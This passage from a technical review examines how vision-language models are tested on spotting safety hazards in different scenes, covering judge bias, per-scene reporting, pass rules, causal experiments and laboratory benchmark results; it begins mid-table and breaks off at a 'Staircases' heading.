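| InternVL3 8B | 90.6 | 92.0 | 68.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.6 | 86.8 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 55.0 | 78.3 | 61.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 31.3 | 64.2 | 19.4 | 33.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second of the 22 models on open-ended questions and 18th on yes/no questions. InternVL3 ranks first on yes/no questions and joint 15th on open-ended ones. The overall score gives half its weight to open-ended questions and a quarter to each of the other two question types. InternVL3 and Claude 4 Sonnet have almost the same overall score, although a developer choosing a model to write inspection reports would have good reason to prefer Claude.

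TSHA's open-ended questions differ from the others in media as well as format, so the developers would have to ask all three types of question about the same pictures to isolate the effect of format.

Gemini's 33.9% on yes/no questions is also surprisingly low, since guessing would give about 50%. Gemini would get a score like this if most of the pictures were safe and it called nearly all of them hazardous. The scoring software may also have failed to recognise some of its answers. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but separate accuracy rates for safe and hazardous pictures would.

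Gemma 3 4B scored 32.1% on the same questions, and tests by Panpatil and colleagues confirm that it raises many false alarms. But the error rates they measured would give an accuracy of at least 60% on any mix of safe and hazardous pictures. Either Gemma raises false alarms much more often on TSHA's pictures, or something else lowered its score.

TSHA's open-ended score doesn't separate missed hazards from invented ones either. Accuracy, which penalises both, makes up 70% of the score, conciseness 20% and coherence 10%. MiMo-RL has an accuracy of 72.0 and InternVL3 has 66.1, but both have an open-ended score of 68.9 because InternVL3 writes shorter and clearer answers. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Ovis2 on TSHA, its open-ended score rose by 8.1 points, and more than half of the gain came from conciseness and coherence.

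These problems are worse when results are split by scene. If the laboratory items are mostly still pictures with yes/no questions and the garage items are mostly videos with open-ended ones, the difference in format alone will make Gemini look much better in garages. Scores for different scenes are comparable only within one format, or when each scene has the same mix of formats.

### When the judge makes mistakes

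Yu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grades for the open-ended answers against those of two other models and human raters. The table shows how many points each judge added to the open-ended score after fine-tuning on TSHA:

| Fine-tuned model | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 10.4 | 11.2 | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3.2 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
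| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

All the judges found some improvement, and Yu and colleagues base their claim on that agreement rather than the size of the gain. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the large disagreement about the 3B model.

GPT-4o also drafted TSHA's answers, so it might favour a model trained to write like it. That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude and DeepSeek-R1 gave the 3B model similar gains. GPT-4o and the human raters differed most on the model before fine-tuning, which scored 61.1 with GPT-4o and 70.9 with the raters. Afterwards the scores were 71.5 and 73.3. The original model may have described real hazards in words that didn't match the reference answers, and people may have been more willing to accept them. If so, fine-tuning would have taught it to write answers that automatic judges score higher.

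Yu and colleagues don't break down the human ratings by scene, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o judges less accurately in some places than in others, though there is good reason to suspect it does. For example, a reference answer for a laboratory picture might omit an unsecured gas cylinder because GPT-4o didn't recognise it as dangerous. A model would then lose points for mentioning the cylinder, because it would count as an invented hazard, but not for overlooking it.

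The labels in EgoSafetyBench show that a model's errors can be very uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the videos, and two people independently checked a sample. Where the two people agreed, Claude's labels matched theirs in every half-second of the plainly safe videos, but in only 73% of half-seconds in videos whose danger depended on context. The two people also disagreed with each other more often about the contextual hazards, so part of the problem is that these cases are hard for people too. This comparison is between types of situation, not types of place, but rare places could easily contain more hazards that take specialist knowledge to recognise.

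If a judge grades some scenes less accurately than others, a model's scores can differ between scenes even when its answers are equally good. Suppose a model gives good answers 80% of the time in both kitchens and laboratories, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the bad answers in both. If the judge also rejects 5% of the good answers about kitchens and 20% of those about laboratories, the model will score 77% in kitchens and 65% in laboratories. The people who check the judge's grades for laboratory answers therefore need to know about laboratory hazards.

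### What to report and how to set a pass rule

Developers can avoid many of these problems by publishing a small table of counts for each format. For each scene, the table should give at least the number of different buildings, hazardous pictures, misses, safe pictures and false alarms. Panpatil and colleagues do something similar for types of reasoning. They give the number of videos with each result, and they leave the miss rate blank for a type with only two unsafe videos out of 254.

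The next table is an invented example for yes/no questions. Each building contributes one picture with a hazard and one without, and the brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

| Scene | Buildings | Hazards missed | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 300 | 18 of 300, 6% (4% to 9%) | 30 of 300, 10% (7% to 14%) | Pass |
| Staircase | 200 | 50 of 200, 25% (20% to 31%) | 20 of 200, 10% (7% to 15%) | Fail |
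| Garage | 60 | 0 of 60, 0% (0% to 6%) | 54 of 60, 90% (80% to 95%) | Fail |
| Laboratory | 20 | 2 of 20, 10% (3% to 30%) | 3 of 20, 15% (5% to 36%) | Undecided |

The limits in this example are 10% for misses and 20% for false alarms. A scene passes if both intervals lie entirely below their limits, fails if either lies entirely above its limit, and otherwise stays undecided. The model misses a quarter of the hazards on stairs and labels almost every garage dangerous, but neither problem is visible in its pooled accuracy of 85%.

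The limits should depend on the use and can differ between scenes. A developer might accept more false alarms in a laboratory that people visit once a day than in a kitchen. But developers should set the limits, like the reporting weights, before they see any results.

Requiring a pass in every scene makes it unlikely that an unsafe model will be approved, since a model that exceeds a limit in one scene has only about a 2.5% chance of passing there. But with 58 scenes, even a good model is likely to fail at least one by chance. A developer testing that many scenes should either use larger samples or approve the model only for the scenes it passed.

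The developers can also check in advance whether a scene has enough hazardous pictures for any model to pass. Under this rule, even a model that misses no hazards needs at least 35 such pictures, so no model could have passed with the 20 from laboratories.

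## Finding out whether the scene causes the failure

A model may score low on garage pictures because it struggles with garages or because those pictures show hazards that are harder to spot. Developers need to know the cause before they act. Training on more garage pictures may help a model that struggles with garages, but a model that struggles with subtle hazards will miss them in kitchens too.

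### A gap that comes from the mix of hazards

Suppose a model finds 95% of obvious hazards and 60% of subtle ones in every room. In a benchmark's kitchens, 80% of the hazards are obvious, and in its garages only 30% are. The model's scores are then:

kitchen: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

garage: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%

The gap is 17.5 percentage points, although the room makes no difference to this model. Standardisation removes such a gap by giving every scene the same mix of hazards:

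standardised score of scene z = Σ q(h) · a(z, h), summed over all hazard types h

Here a(z, h) is the model's accuracy on hazards of type h in scene z, and q(h) is the share of type h in the chosen mix. If half the hazards are obvious and half are subtle, the model scores 77.5% in both rooms. Its scores in the two rooms would also be equal under any other shared mix.

Standardisation doesn't remove a real scene effect, but the chosen mix can change its size. Suppose the model finds only 50% of subtle hazards in garages and performs as before otherwise:

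| Mix of hazards | Kitchen | Garage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each room's own mix | 88% | 63.5% | 24.5 points |
| 80% obvious in both | 88% | 86% | 2 points |
| 50% obvious in both | 77.5% | 72.5% | 5 points |
| 30% obvious in both | 70.5% | 63.5% | 7 points |

Developers should therefore publish accuracy for each hazard type in each scene, which would show that this model's problem is with subtle hazards in garages. People should decide which hazards are subtle before seeing the model's answers, because otherwise "subtle" could just mean "missed by the model".

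Yao and colleagues' results show how much the mix of hazards can matter for real models. In their simulated home, GPT-5.5 found 57.1% of the trip hazards but only 9.0% of the fire hazards, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro found 39.8% and 43.3%. Suppose these rates hold in every room, all the hazards in a hallway are trip hazards, and a kitchen has equal numbers of trip and fire hazards. GPT-5.5 would then find 57% of the hazards in the hallway and 33% in the kitchen, so it would seem to have a serious weakness in kitchens. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro would find 40% and 42%.

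Standardisation can only correct for differences the developers have recorded, and it needs examples of every hazard type in every scene. Eleven garage pictures across seven hazard types would average fewer than two per type, too few to standardise reliably.

### Five possible causes

If a gap remains after standardisation, it could have at least five causes. Developers can check each one with a small experiment:

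| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects | Crop the picture to the object and ask what it is | The model names it wrongly |
| Unusual viewpoint or light | Photograph kitchen hazards from the same angle and in the same light | The model misses more of them in the kitchen too |
| Reliance on the background | Keep the object and replace the room | The model's answer changes |
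| Few such places in the training data | Train copies of the model on different numbers of garage pictures | The miss rate falls as the number rises |
| Missing knowledge of the hazard | Describe the hazard in words and ask whether it is dangerous | The model calls it safe |

These causes can also combine. A model that has seen few laboratories may neither recognise a gas cylinder nor have learned that it should be chained to the wall.

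Lu and colleagues tried to distinguish missed details from missing knowledge in GuardianBench, their set of generated household scenes, each paired with a safe and a dangerous instruction. Every model had to describe the scene, state the relevant safety knowledge and predict the outcome before judging the instruction. GPT-5.2 then compared these explanations with the reference explanations. In 78.2% of the 16,028 missed hazards, the model's explanation omitted the crucial detail. For example, one model approved putting a platter of meat and cheese on a balcony table, and its explanation omitted the hot sunlight on the table. In another 19.3%, the explanation included the detail but not the danger. One included a warming tray and paper napkins but not the risk of fire.

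The 19.3% probably understates how often knowledge is missing. The audit assigned each error to the earliest stage that failed, so when a model missed both the detail and the danger, the error counted only as a missed detail. A model without the knowledge that sunlight spoils meat is also less likely to mention the sun.

A model's lack of knowledge about a hazard could easily look like a scene effect, because some hazards are concentrated in certain places. Choi and colleagues found that general-purpose models predicted fires, electric shocks, slips and cuts too readily, but often overlooked crushing, contamination and chemical exposure. A laboratory benchmark with many chemical hazards would therefore be difficult for these models even if the laboratory setting itself caused them no trouble.

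### Do models rely on the background?

Early experiments on background reliance used image classifiers trained on skewed data, such as the one that learned to associate water with waterbirds. VLMs learn from much larger and more varied data, so it isn't obvious that they behave the same way. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for similar mistakes in VLMs, starting with questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly.

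Yang and colleagues collected 11,225 errors from existing benchmarks. Using GPT-4o, they attributed 1,717 of these to a misleading feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of those cases, an image model generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. If an umbrella had misled the model about the weather, for example, both sets would show sunshine but only one would include umbrellas. The researchers kept the 124 cases where the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

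The best of 15 VLMs scored 37.9% on the 124 original questions, slightly below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The scores on the original questions are low partly because GPT-4o had got every one of those questions wrong before they were selected. The 124 cases are only about 1% of the errors that Yang and colleagues started with. Their strict selection may have missed many genuine cases, but it gives no reason to think that most VLM errors come from misleading features.

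Background scenery can account for at most 28% of the 124 cases. In 37%, a visually dominant object misled the model, and in 33%, the problem was objects that often appear together.

Warning the models about misleading features helped. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original questions and fell by only about two points on ordinary questions. It may therefore have been able to detect the evidence it needed in some of the pictures. But the warning could also have made it avoid the most obvious answer, which was usually wrong in this set.

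Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *ORIC*. They took 50 yes/no questions that the scene helped answer correctly and changed the object in each so that the scene became misleading. For a picture of a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a baseball bat, and both were present. For a country scene with a cow, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, and neither was present. The four models' F1 scores fell from 96–100 to 58–61, not far above guessing.

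Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between object and scene, since the pictures were identical. The mismatch is probably part of the reason, but the new objects may also have been harder to see. A model that reports a sheep may have mistaken the cow for one, whatever the background. The drop was also smaller in their main benchmark of 2,000 questions, where GPT-5 scored 78.6 and the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6.

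*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises a similar objection to tests of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The CounterAnimals benchmark compares CLIP's accuracy on animals in usual and unusual surroundings, but in most failures CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. CLIP can also identify an animal correctly from its background, such as a water ouzel from the water around it. A lower score in unusual surroundings is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the background, unless the test also keeps the object the same.

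*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticizes evaluations that report only an overall error rate. Such a rate doesn't show whether a model responded to the object or to its usual background.

There is fairly strong evidence that context can mislead VLMs, but it doesn't show that they will do badly in rare scenes. Most of it concerns objects that don't fit their surroundings, whereas a petrol can belongs in a garage. A model that relies on the background might be better at finding the can there than in a bedroom. It might also report a petrol can in a garage that has none, so a test of background reliance needs safe pictures too.

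### How often the training data show a place

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied whether models do better on things that appear more often in their training data (*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*). They compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including scene names from SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. They then counted the images of each concept in five large training datasets. They included an image only if the concept appeared in its caption and an automatic tagger found it in the picture.

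They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators, and found that it followed a log-linear pattern:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training images)

Each tenfold increase in training images adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after seeing 1,000 images and 50% after seeing 10,000, it would need about 100,000 to reach 60%.

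Models do better on concepts that are common in their training data, and near-copies of the test images don't seem to fully explain this. Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million training images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and trained on the rest. Concept frequency still predicted performance. They also found that the same concepts tend to be rare in different web datasets, so using a different web collection may not make up for a shortage of images of some kind of place.

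The study is from 2024 and didn't test VLMs that answer in text. It measured how well CLIP could match a picture with a name or caption, which is easier than finding a hazard. A VLM could recognise a garage and still miss the petrol can beside the heater. The study makes it plausible that a shortage of training images causes failures in rare scenes, but it doesn't show how much of any particular gap is due to that shortage.

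A developer could check whether the scene causes the failure by counting how often each benchmark scene appears in an open training dataset and comparing the counts with standardised scores. The developer should also count combinations of objects and places, because cables and laboratories may both be common in the data while pictures of frayed cables in laboratories are rare.

### The same hazard in different rooms

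The most direct way to test for a scene effect is to put the same hazard in two kinds of room:

1. Choose hazards that could occur in both rooms and are equally dangerous in both, such as a frayed cable on the floor.
2. Photograph each hazard in a kitchen and in a garage from the same distance and angle and in similar light.
3. Photograph both rooms again without the hazard.
4. Ask the model the same question about all four pictures.
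5. Compare the results pair by pair, separately for the hazardous and the safe pictures.

Here are invented results for 200 pairs of hazardous pictures:

| | Found in the garage | Missed in the garage |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the kitchen | 140 | 30 |
| Missed in the kitchen | 6 | 24 |

The model found 85% of the hazards in kitchens and 73% in garages. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference, using only the pairs where the model succeeded in one room and failed in the other. If b is the number of hazards found only in the kitchen and c the number found only in the garage, then:

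χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 16

If the room made no difference, the 36 pairs should split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 about 7 times in 100,000, according to the exact version of the test, which is better when there are few such pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 6 to 18 percentage points. It would be 4 to 20 if the same scores had come from separate sets of pictures. Both intervals would be too narrow if the 200 garage pictures came from only ten garages.

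The safe pictures show whether the model simply labels one room dangerous more often than another. This is a realistic concern, since Gemini-2.5-Pro labeled 83.3% of the harmless cases risky in Choi and colleagues' tests.

A performance gap in this test can't come from the type of hazard, the angle or the light, because these are the same within each pair. It could still come from the clutter around the object, the model's reliance on the background or a shortage of garages in its training data. The checks in the table of causes can help tell these causes apart.

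Developers can save time by pasting the hazard into existing photographs with an image editor, but this can spoil the comparison. The pasted cable may have a visible edge or no shadow, which makes it easier to spot. A generative editor may also change other parts of the picture, or make the cable larger in one room than the other. If the kitchen pictures are original photographs and the garage pictures are edited, the editing could be causing any gap in the results.

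The best protection against editing artifacts is to paste each hazard into a different kitchen as well as into a garage, then compare the two edited pictures. Several people should also look for the hazards in both sets of pictures. If they find a hazard less often in the garages, it is probably harder to see there.

Moving the hazard can also change the correct answer. A can of petrol may be acceptable on a garage shelf but not in a bedroom. MSSBench deliberately keeps the request the same and changes the scene to make the request safe or unsafe. This tests whether a model responds to relevant differences between scenes, but a test of whether the scene causes a failure should change only things that don't affect the danger.

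### The same room with different instructions

Lu and colleagues keep the scene fixed and change the instruction. In one living room, the robot can safely light a candle on the coffee table, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. A model that relies only on the room will classify both instructions the same way, so it will get one of them wrong.

A model gets credit for a GuardianBench pair only if it approves the safe instruction and rejects the dangerous one. The average pair accuracy of the 13 main models was 24.1%. Their answers divide as follows:

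| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both verdicts correct | 24.1% |
| Same verdict for both instructions | 70.0% |
| Both verdicts wrong | 5.9% |

The models' main problem was that they usually gave both instructions in a pair the same verdict. GPT-5.2, for example, approved both instructions in 81.2% of the pairs and got only 15.7% of the pairs right, below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each instruction. When the models gave different verdicts, they were right about four times in five, so they weren't answering at random.

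Generated pictures don't seem to fully explain the failures, since the 16 models still averaged only 49.4% pair accuracy on the REAL50 photographs.

These results don't show that the models based their verdicts on the room. Models that did so should approve both instructions in rooms that look safe and reject both in rooms that look dangerous. But Lu and colleagues had removed visibly dangerous scenes, so a model could have approved everything either because the rooms looked safe or because it tends to approve any instruction.

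The design could still help test for a scene effect, because a model can't raise its pair accuracy by approving or rejecting everything. Lu and colleagues break down the errors by hazard category but not by location. If the hazards are comparable, which would need checking, their 267 kitchens and 137 basements would be enough to detect a gap of about 13 percentage points for a typical model with 80% power.

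Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,418 GuardianBench examples raised its pair accuracy from 27.7% to 90.8% on pairs it hadn't seen. This suggests that the model could already see the relevant details, but it may instead have learned patterns in how the dangerous instructions were worded. Models that judged the instructions without the pictures found nearly all of them harmless, but a model trained on the answers could pick up differences that those judges ignored. Training another copy on the instructions alone would show how well the wording predicts the answers.

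### Testing in unseen buildings

Developers who keep training and test buildings separate can also measure how much a fine-tuned model depends on knowing the building, by testing it on new pictures from both groups of buildings. If it finds 85% of the hazards in new pictures of the training garages and 70% in unseen garages with a similar mix of hazards, the 15-point difference measures that dependence.

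Yao and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model, Qwen3-VL-4B, only in an unseen simulated home. Behind the rise in its F1 from 18.7 to 45.3 was an improvement on every type of hazard:

| Hazard type | Different hazards in the test home | Found before training | Found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 101 | 26.2% | 49.3% |
| Falling object | 56 | 0.7% | 14.9% |
| Fire | 34 | 1.7% | 51.0% |
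| Child safety | 13 | 3.9% | 23.6% |
| Electric shock | 5 | 6.5% | 27.7% |

This is good evidence that the training helped in a new home, but it is weaker than one would expect from 1,000 test tasks. The tasks combine only 209 different hazards in a single home, so each hazard appears about 14 times on average. The five electric-shock hazards appear 174 times in all, so the improvement on that type could come from learning to spot one or two of them.

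Part of the improvement also came from learning to search. The trained model spent 43% of its actions walking, while the off-the-shelf models moved little. When Yao and colleagues limited the models to a single fixed view, the trained model's F1 fell to 24.8, and its lead over GPT-5.5 shrank from 14.5 points to 1.8. The improvement would probably be much smaller on photographs, because a model can't walk around in them.

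The training and test homes have the same four room types (kitchens, bedrooms, living rooms and bathrooms), so the result is no evidence that the model's skills would transfer to a garage or a laboratory.

### Leaving one kind of scene out of training

To test transfer to a new kind of place, developers can train two copies of a model, one with garages and one without:

1. Train one copy on all the scenes.
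2. Train the other without garages, replacing them with the same number of pictures from other scenes and keeping the hazard mix the same.
3. Test both copies on the same garages and kitchens, all from unseen buildings.
4. Compare how much the missing garages raise the miss rate in each kind of room.
5. Repeat the training several times, because two runs on identical data can also give different results.

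The results might look like this:

| Training set | Miss rate in kitchens | Miss rate in garages |
|---|---|---|
| With garages | 12% | 20% |
| Without garages | 12% | 29% |

In this invented example, leaving garage pictures out of training raises the miss rate by nine points in garages and not at all in kitchens. The model trained with them therefore learned something from those pictures that it couldn't learn from the other scenes. Its miss rate is still eight points higher in garages than in kitchens. That gap must have another cause, such as harder hazards or too few garage pictures even in the full training set.

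Replacing the garages in step 2 is important. Kitchens account for 1,255 of the 3,400 tasks in Yao and colleagues' training set, so leaving them out without replacing them would remove more than a third of the training data, and the model might do worse everywhere. Bathrooms would be easier to leave out because they account for only 577 tasks, and the test home already has 250 bathroom tasks.

Developers also must decide what counts as the same kind of scene. If they leave out garages but keep workshops and storage rooms, the remaining data will still include workbenches, petrol cans and crowded shelves. A small increase in the miss rate would then show only that garages are similar to the remaining scenes. Leaving out all three would be a harder test, and probably a more informative one for anyone who wants to use the model in an entirely new kind of place.

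This test takes little compute for small models. One training run by Lu and colleagues took about 6.5 hours on a single consumer graphics card, so leaving out each of GuardianBench's eight locations in turn would take about 52 hours.

The copy fine-tuned without garage pictures may still have learned from some in its earlier training, so a good result doesn't show that it can handle a kind of place absent from all its training data. Testing that would require training a model from scratch without garage pictures, which is far too expensive for most benchmark developers. They can, however, fine-tune copies on 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 garage pictures while keeping the total number of pictures the same. If the miss rate falls steadily with each tenfold increase, a shortage of such pictures is probably part of the problem. If it hardly changes, the developers should look at the hazards, the viewpoint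 or the model's safety knowledge before collecting more garage pictures.

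## What tests in laboratories, on staircases and in garages have found

Two benchmarks from 2026 test VLMs on laboratory hazards, one with a robot's cameras in a real laboratory and the other mostly with generated pictures. Most models did poorly on both. But neither benchmark puts the same hazards in a kitchen or a living room, so they can't show whether models do worse in laboratories than at home. Household benchmarks provide even less evidence about staircases and garages, because they contain few pictures of these places or don't report separate scores for them.

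### A robot in a real laboratory

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood (a ventilated cabinet for handling chemicals), using a robot with cameras on its head, torso and both wrists. A model gets the four camera views and an instruction, such as capping an alcohol lamp and moving it to a stand, and has to decide what the robot should do.

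The tasks have four risk levels. At the first, the robot can go ahead, and at the second it can go ahead with extra care. At the third, the scene contains a hazard, such as broken glass or a leaking chemical, and the robot should stop and alert someone. At the fourth and highest, the scene is normal but the instruction breaks safety rules, so the robot should refuse.

The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. They also answered in a semi-open format, naming the unsafe factors in a scene and the hazards those factors create, rating the risk and writing a plan. GPT-5.2 had the highest semi-open score of the models. The table compares it with people trained in the field.

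| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all questions | 92.0% | 76.4% |
| Questions about what is visible | 88.4% | 69.3% |
| Questions about causes and consequences | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| Questions about what to do | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| Semi-open score | 87.3% | 53.7% |
| Unsafe factors found | 84.8% | 70.4% |
| Reported factors that match the reference | 89.6% | 41.8% |
| High-risk tasks rated too low | 5.5% | 32.9% |

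The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 32.0% "in professional laboratory scenarios". This is the average gap, in percentage points, between the multiple-choice and semi-open scores of the 26 models in the main results. Both formats use the same laboratory tasks, so the figure does not measure a fall from everyday scenes to laboratories, or how models perform in homes.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. The multiple-choice score is the share of correct answers, while the semi-open score averages ten measures, some much stricter. A model that names all three unsafe factors in a scene, plus three that aren't there, gets 100% on one measure and 50% on two others. Two InternVL3.5 models also scored almost zero on every measure of their plans, although one answered 72.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They may have failed to write their plans in the required form. Without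 those two models, the average gap is 30 points.

People lost only 4.7 points between the formats, so strict scoring probably isn't the main reason for the models' drop. But the people may have had an advantage if their training taught them how the annotators use categories such as "unsafe factor".

GPT-5.2 found 70.4% of the unsafe factors in an average task, but the scoring gives full marks for any task that has no unsafe factors. Such tasks make up at most 12.1% of the set, because one weak model averaged only 12.1% on the same measure. On the other tasks, GPT-5.2 therefore missed an average of between 30% and 34% of the unsafe factors. More than half of the factors it reported didn't match the reference. These may be false alarms, or real problems that the annotators left out.

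The high-risk results are less precise than they look. The percentages imply that 70 of the 164 tasks are at the two highest risk levels, and that GPT-5.2 rated 23 of them too low, or 33% (95% confidence interval 23% to 44%). The smaller GPT-5 mini rated only 10 of the 70 too low.

### Dangerous scenes and dangerous instructions

Sun and colleagues give more detail for two models, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The counts below follow from their percentages.

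| Task | Correct response | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something in the scene is wrong | Stop and alert someone | 12 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| The instruction breaks safety rules | Refuse | 37 of 42 | 35 of 42 |

Both models usually refused dangerous instructions but stopped for only about half of the dangerous scenes. They may recognise danger more easily in words than in pictures. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of task call for different responses. A model that noticed broken glass and planned to work around it would count as failing to stop.

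Claude gave valid ratings for 89 lower-risk tasks and rated 29 of them too high, compared with 15 of 94 for GPT-4o. These counts include tasks moved only from the lowest risk level to the second, so they aren't quite false-alarm rates. But they suggest that Claude did slightly better on dangerous scenes partly because it was more cautious in general.

On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 scored 19 points below people on what is visible but only 7 points below on causes and consequences. Sun and colleagues think glassware is a large part of the problem. Their attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of a picture, showed little weight on transparent containers. These maps are weak evidence, because a model can give an object little weight and still use it. More convincingly, the models recognised glassware and hazard symbols better in a separate test when the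 researchers increased the resolution from 300 × 300 to 700 × 700 pixels.

Close views from the wrist cameras also helped. They show less of the room than the head camera but were more useful for judging fine details of a hazard. A household robot could easily have the same difficulties, since a wine glass at the edge of a kitchen counter is as transparent as a beaker. If small or transparent objects explain most of the failures, the laboratory setting may matter little.

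These results are hard to compare with those from household benchmarks, because differences between the tests could easily outweigh differences between the places. GPT-5.2 approved at least 81% of the dangerous instructions in the household scenes of Lu and colleagues, but underrated the risk of 33% of the high-risk laboratory tasks. The prompt may explain part of this gap, because Sun and colleagues told the model that it was a safety robot in a chemical laboratory and explained the four risk levels. When they removed the safety rules from the prompt for GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, safety performance fell substantially.

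The researchers report results by risk level and task complexity, but not by location (workbench, fume hood or sink). Models were worse at recognising hazards in longer tasks, so a comparison of the three locations would have to account for task length.

### Laboratory hazards in text and in pictures

LabSafety Bench, an older benchmark, mainly tests knowledge of laboratory safety through questions and written scenarios. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark has few picture questions and that these mostly test whether a model recognises laboratory signs. The paper also notes that the questions tell the model where to look, which is guidance a model monitoring a camera feed would not have.

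They therefore made pictures from the benchmark's 404 written scenarios, except ten that a single picture couldn't show. GPT-5 turned each scenario into a scene graph, a list of objects and their relationships like those Choi and colleagues used, and an image model drew five pictures from each graph. After a check by Gemini 3 Pro, 1,207 pictures of 362 scenarios remained. About 37% show a hazard, such as a chemical spill or missing eye protection.

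The researchers then asked seven VLMs whether each scene was hazardous, giving them the picture, the scene graph as text, or both. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for six of the models. It leaves out Llama 3.2, which gave more than half of its picture-only answers in an invalid format.

| Model | Picture only | Picture, with the model writing a scene graph first | Text only | Picture and text |
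|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86 | 85 | 96 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85 | 85 | 96 | 92 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 68 | 78 | 93 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 70 | 94 | 86 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 61 | 69 | 92 | 89 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0 | 22 | 54 | 11 |

The text in these results describes the objects and their positions but leaves out labels such as "flammable", so the models had to work out the danger themselves. A model that called every picture hazardous would have an F1 of 54. With pictures alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 scored only slightly higher.

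Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the safety rules but have trouble identifying how objects in a picture relate to each other. Qwen, Claude and Mistral each improved by 8 to 10 points when they described the scene before judging it, which supports this conclusion. The two Gemini models gained nothing, but they had less room to improve.

The text may also be easier because each scene graph contains only the key objects, so the model doesn't have to pick them out from the walls, shelves and other equipment in a picture of the same scene. Giving models a picture with a short written hint, such as the names of the key objects, would help separate the difficulty of finding those objects from the difficulty of understanding how they relate.

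Another reason for doubt is that adding the picture to the text lowered every model's score, including Llama 3.2's. The picture may have distracted the models. It may also not have matched the reference answer, which GPT-5 took from the written scenario and people checked. For example, if the text described a spill but the picture failed to show it, a model that correctly saw no spill in the picture would lose a point.

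The check by Gemini 3 Pro was meant to remove such pictures, but it agreed with human annotators on only 63.2% of a sample of 394. Chakraborty and colleagues found that it sometimes rejected good pictures because it missed small details, such as a tear in a glove. The remaining pictures are therefore probably easier than the full set. They may also favour Gemini, because Gemini 3 Pro helped choose them and was then tested on them. This could explain some of the two Gemini models' lead of at least 17 points over the others with pictures alone.

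The researchers had also considered GPT-5.2 Pro for the check, but its answers matched the annotators' only 21.3% of the time. In one case, it wrongly labeled a laboratory hazardous because of a biohazard waste container that was where it should be. Zhou found similar false alarms on building sites, where a worker and a machine in the same picture were often enough to trigger a warning. Laboratories are full of objects that people associate with danger, so a test there needs plenty of pictures of safe laboratories with warning signs, waste containers and gas cylinders.

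The results by scientific field don't show any one field to be difficult for every model. Given only pictures, Gemini 3 Pro had F1 scores of 90 on chemistry and 74 on cryogenic liquids, such as liquid nitrogen, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66 and 75. F1 also depends on the share of pictures that show a hazard, which differs between fields.

### Does training on generated laboratories help with real ones?

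Chakraborty and colleagues trained three small VLMs to write a scene graph before giving a verdict. They rewarded the models for the right format and the right verdict, and penalised them when their attention fell outside the relevant part of the picture. On 256 generated test pictures, Qwen3.5-2B's miss rate fell from 78% to 31%, and 98% of its alarms were still correct. The test and training pictures show different scenarios but come from the same generator.

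The researchers also collected 21 real photographs from the web, of which 13 show a hazard and eight don't. Before training, each of the three models found one of the 13 hazards. Afterwards, Qwen3.5-2B found seven and the other two found four each, with no false alarms.

This is encouraging, because the models had trained only on generated laboratories. But with only 13 hazards, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.5-2B's detection rate is wide, from 29% to 77%. Most of the photographs also show a single obvious violation, so they are easier than a working laboratory with several people and crowded benches.

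The training also helped on scenes derived from SafeAgentBench, a set of robot tasks outside laboratories, so at least part of what the models learned wasn't specific to laboratories. A direct comparison of laboratories and homes would need household scenarios made with the same generator, check and share of hazards. If the gap between performance on text and on pictures were equally large in kitchens, the main problem would be reading pictures in general.

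### Staircases

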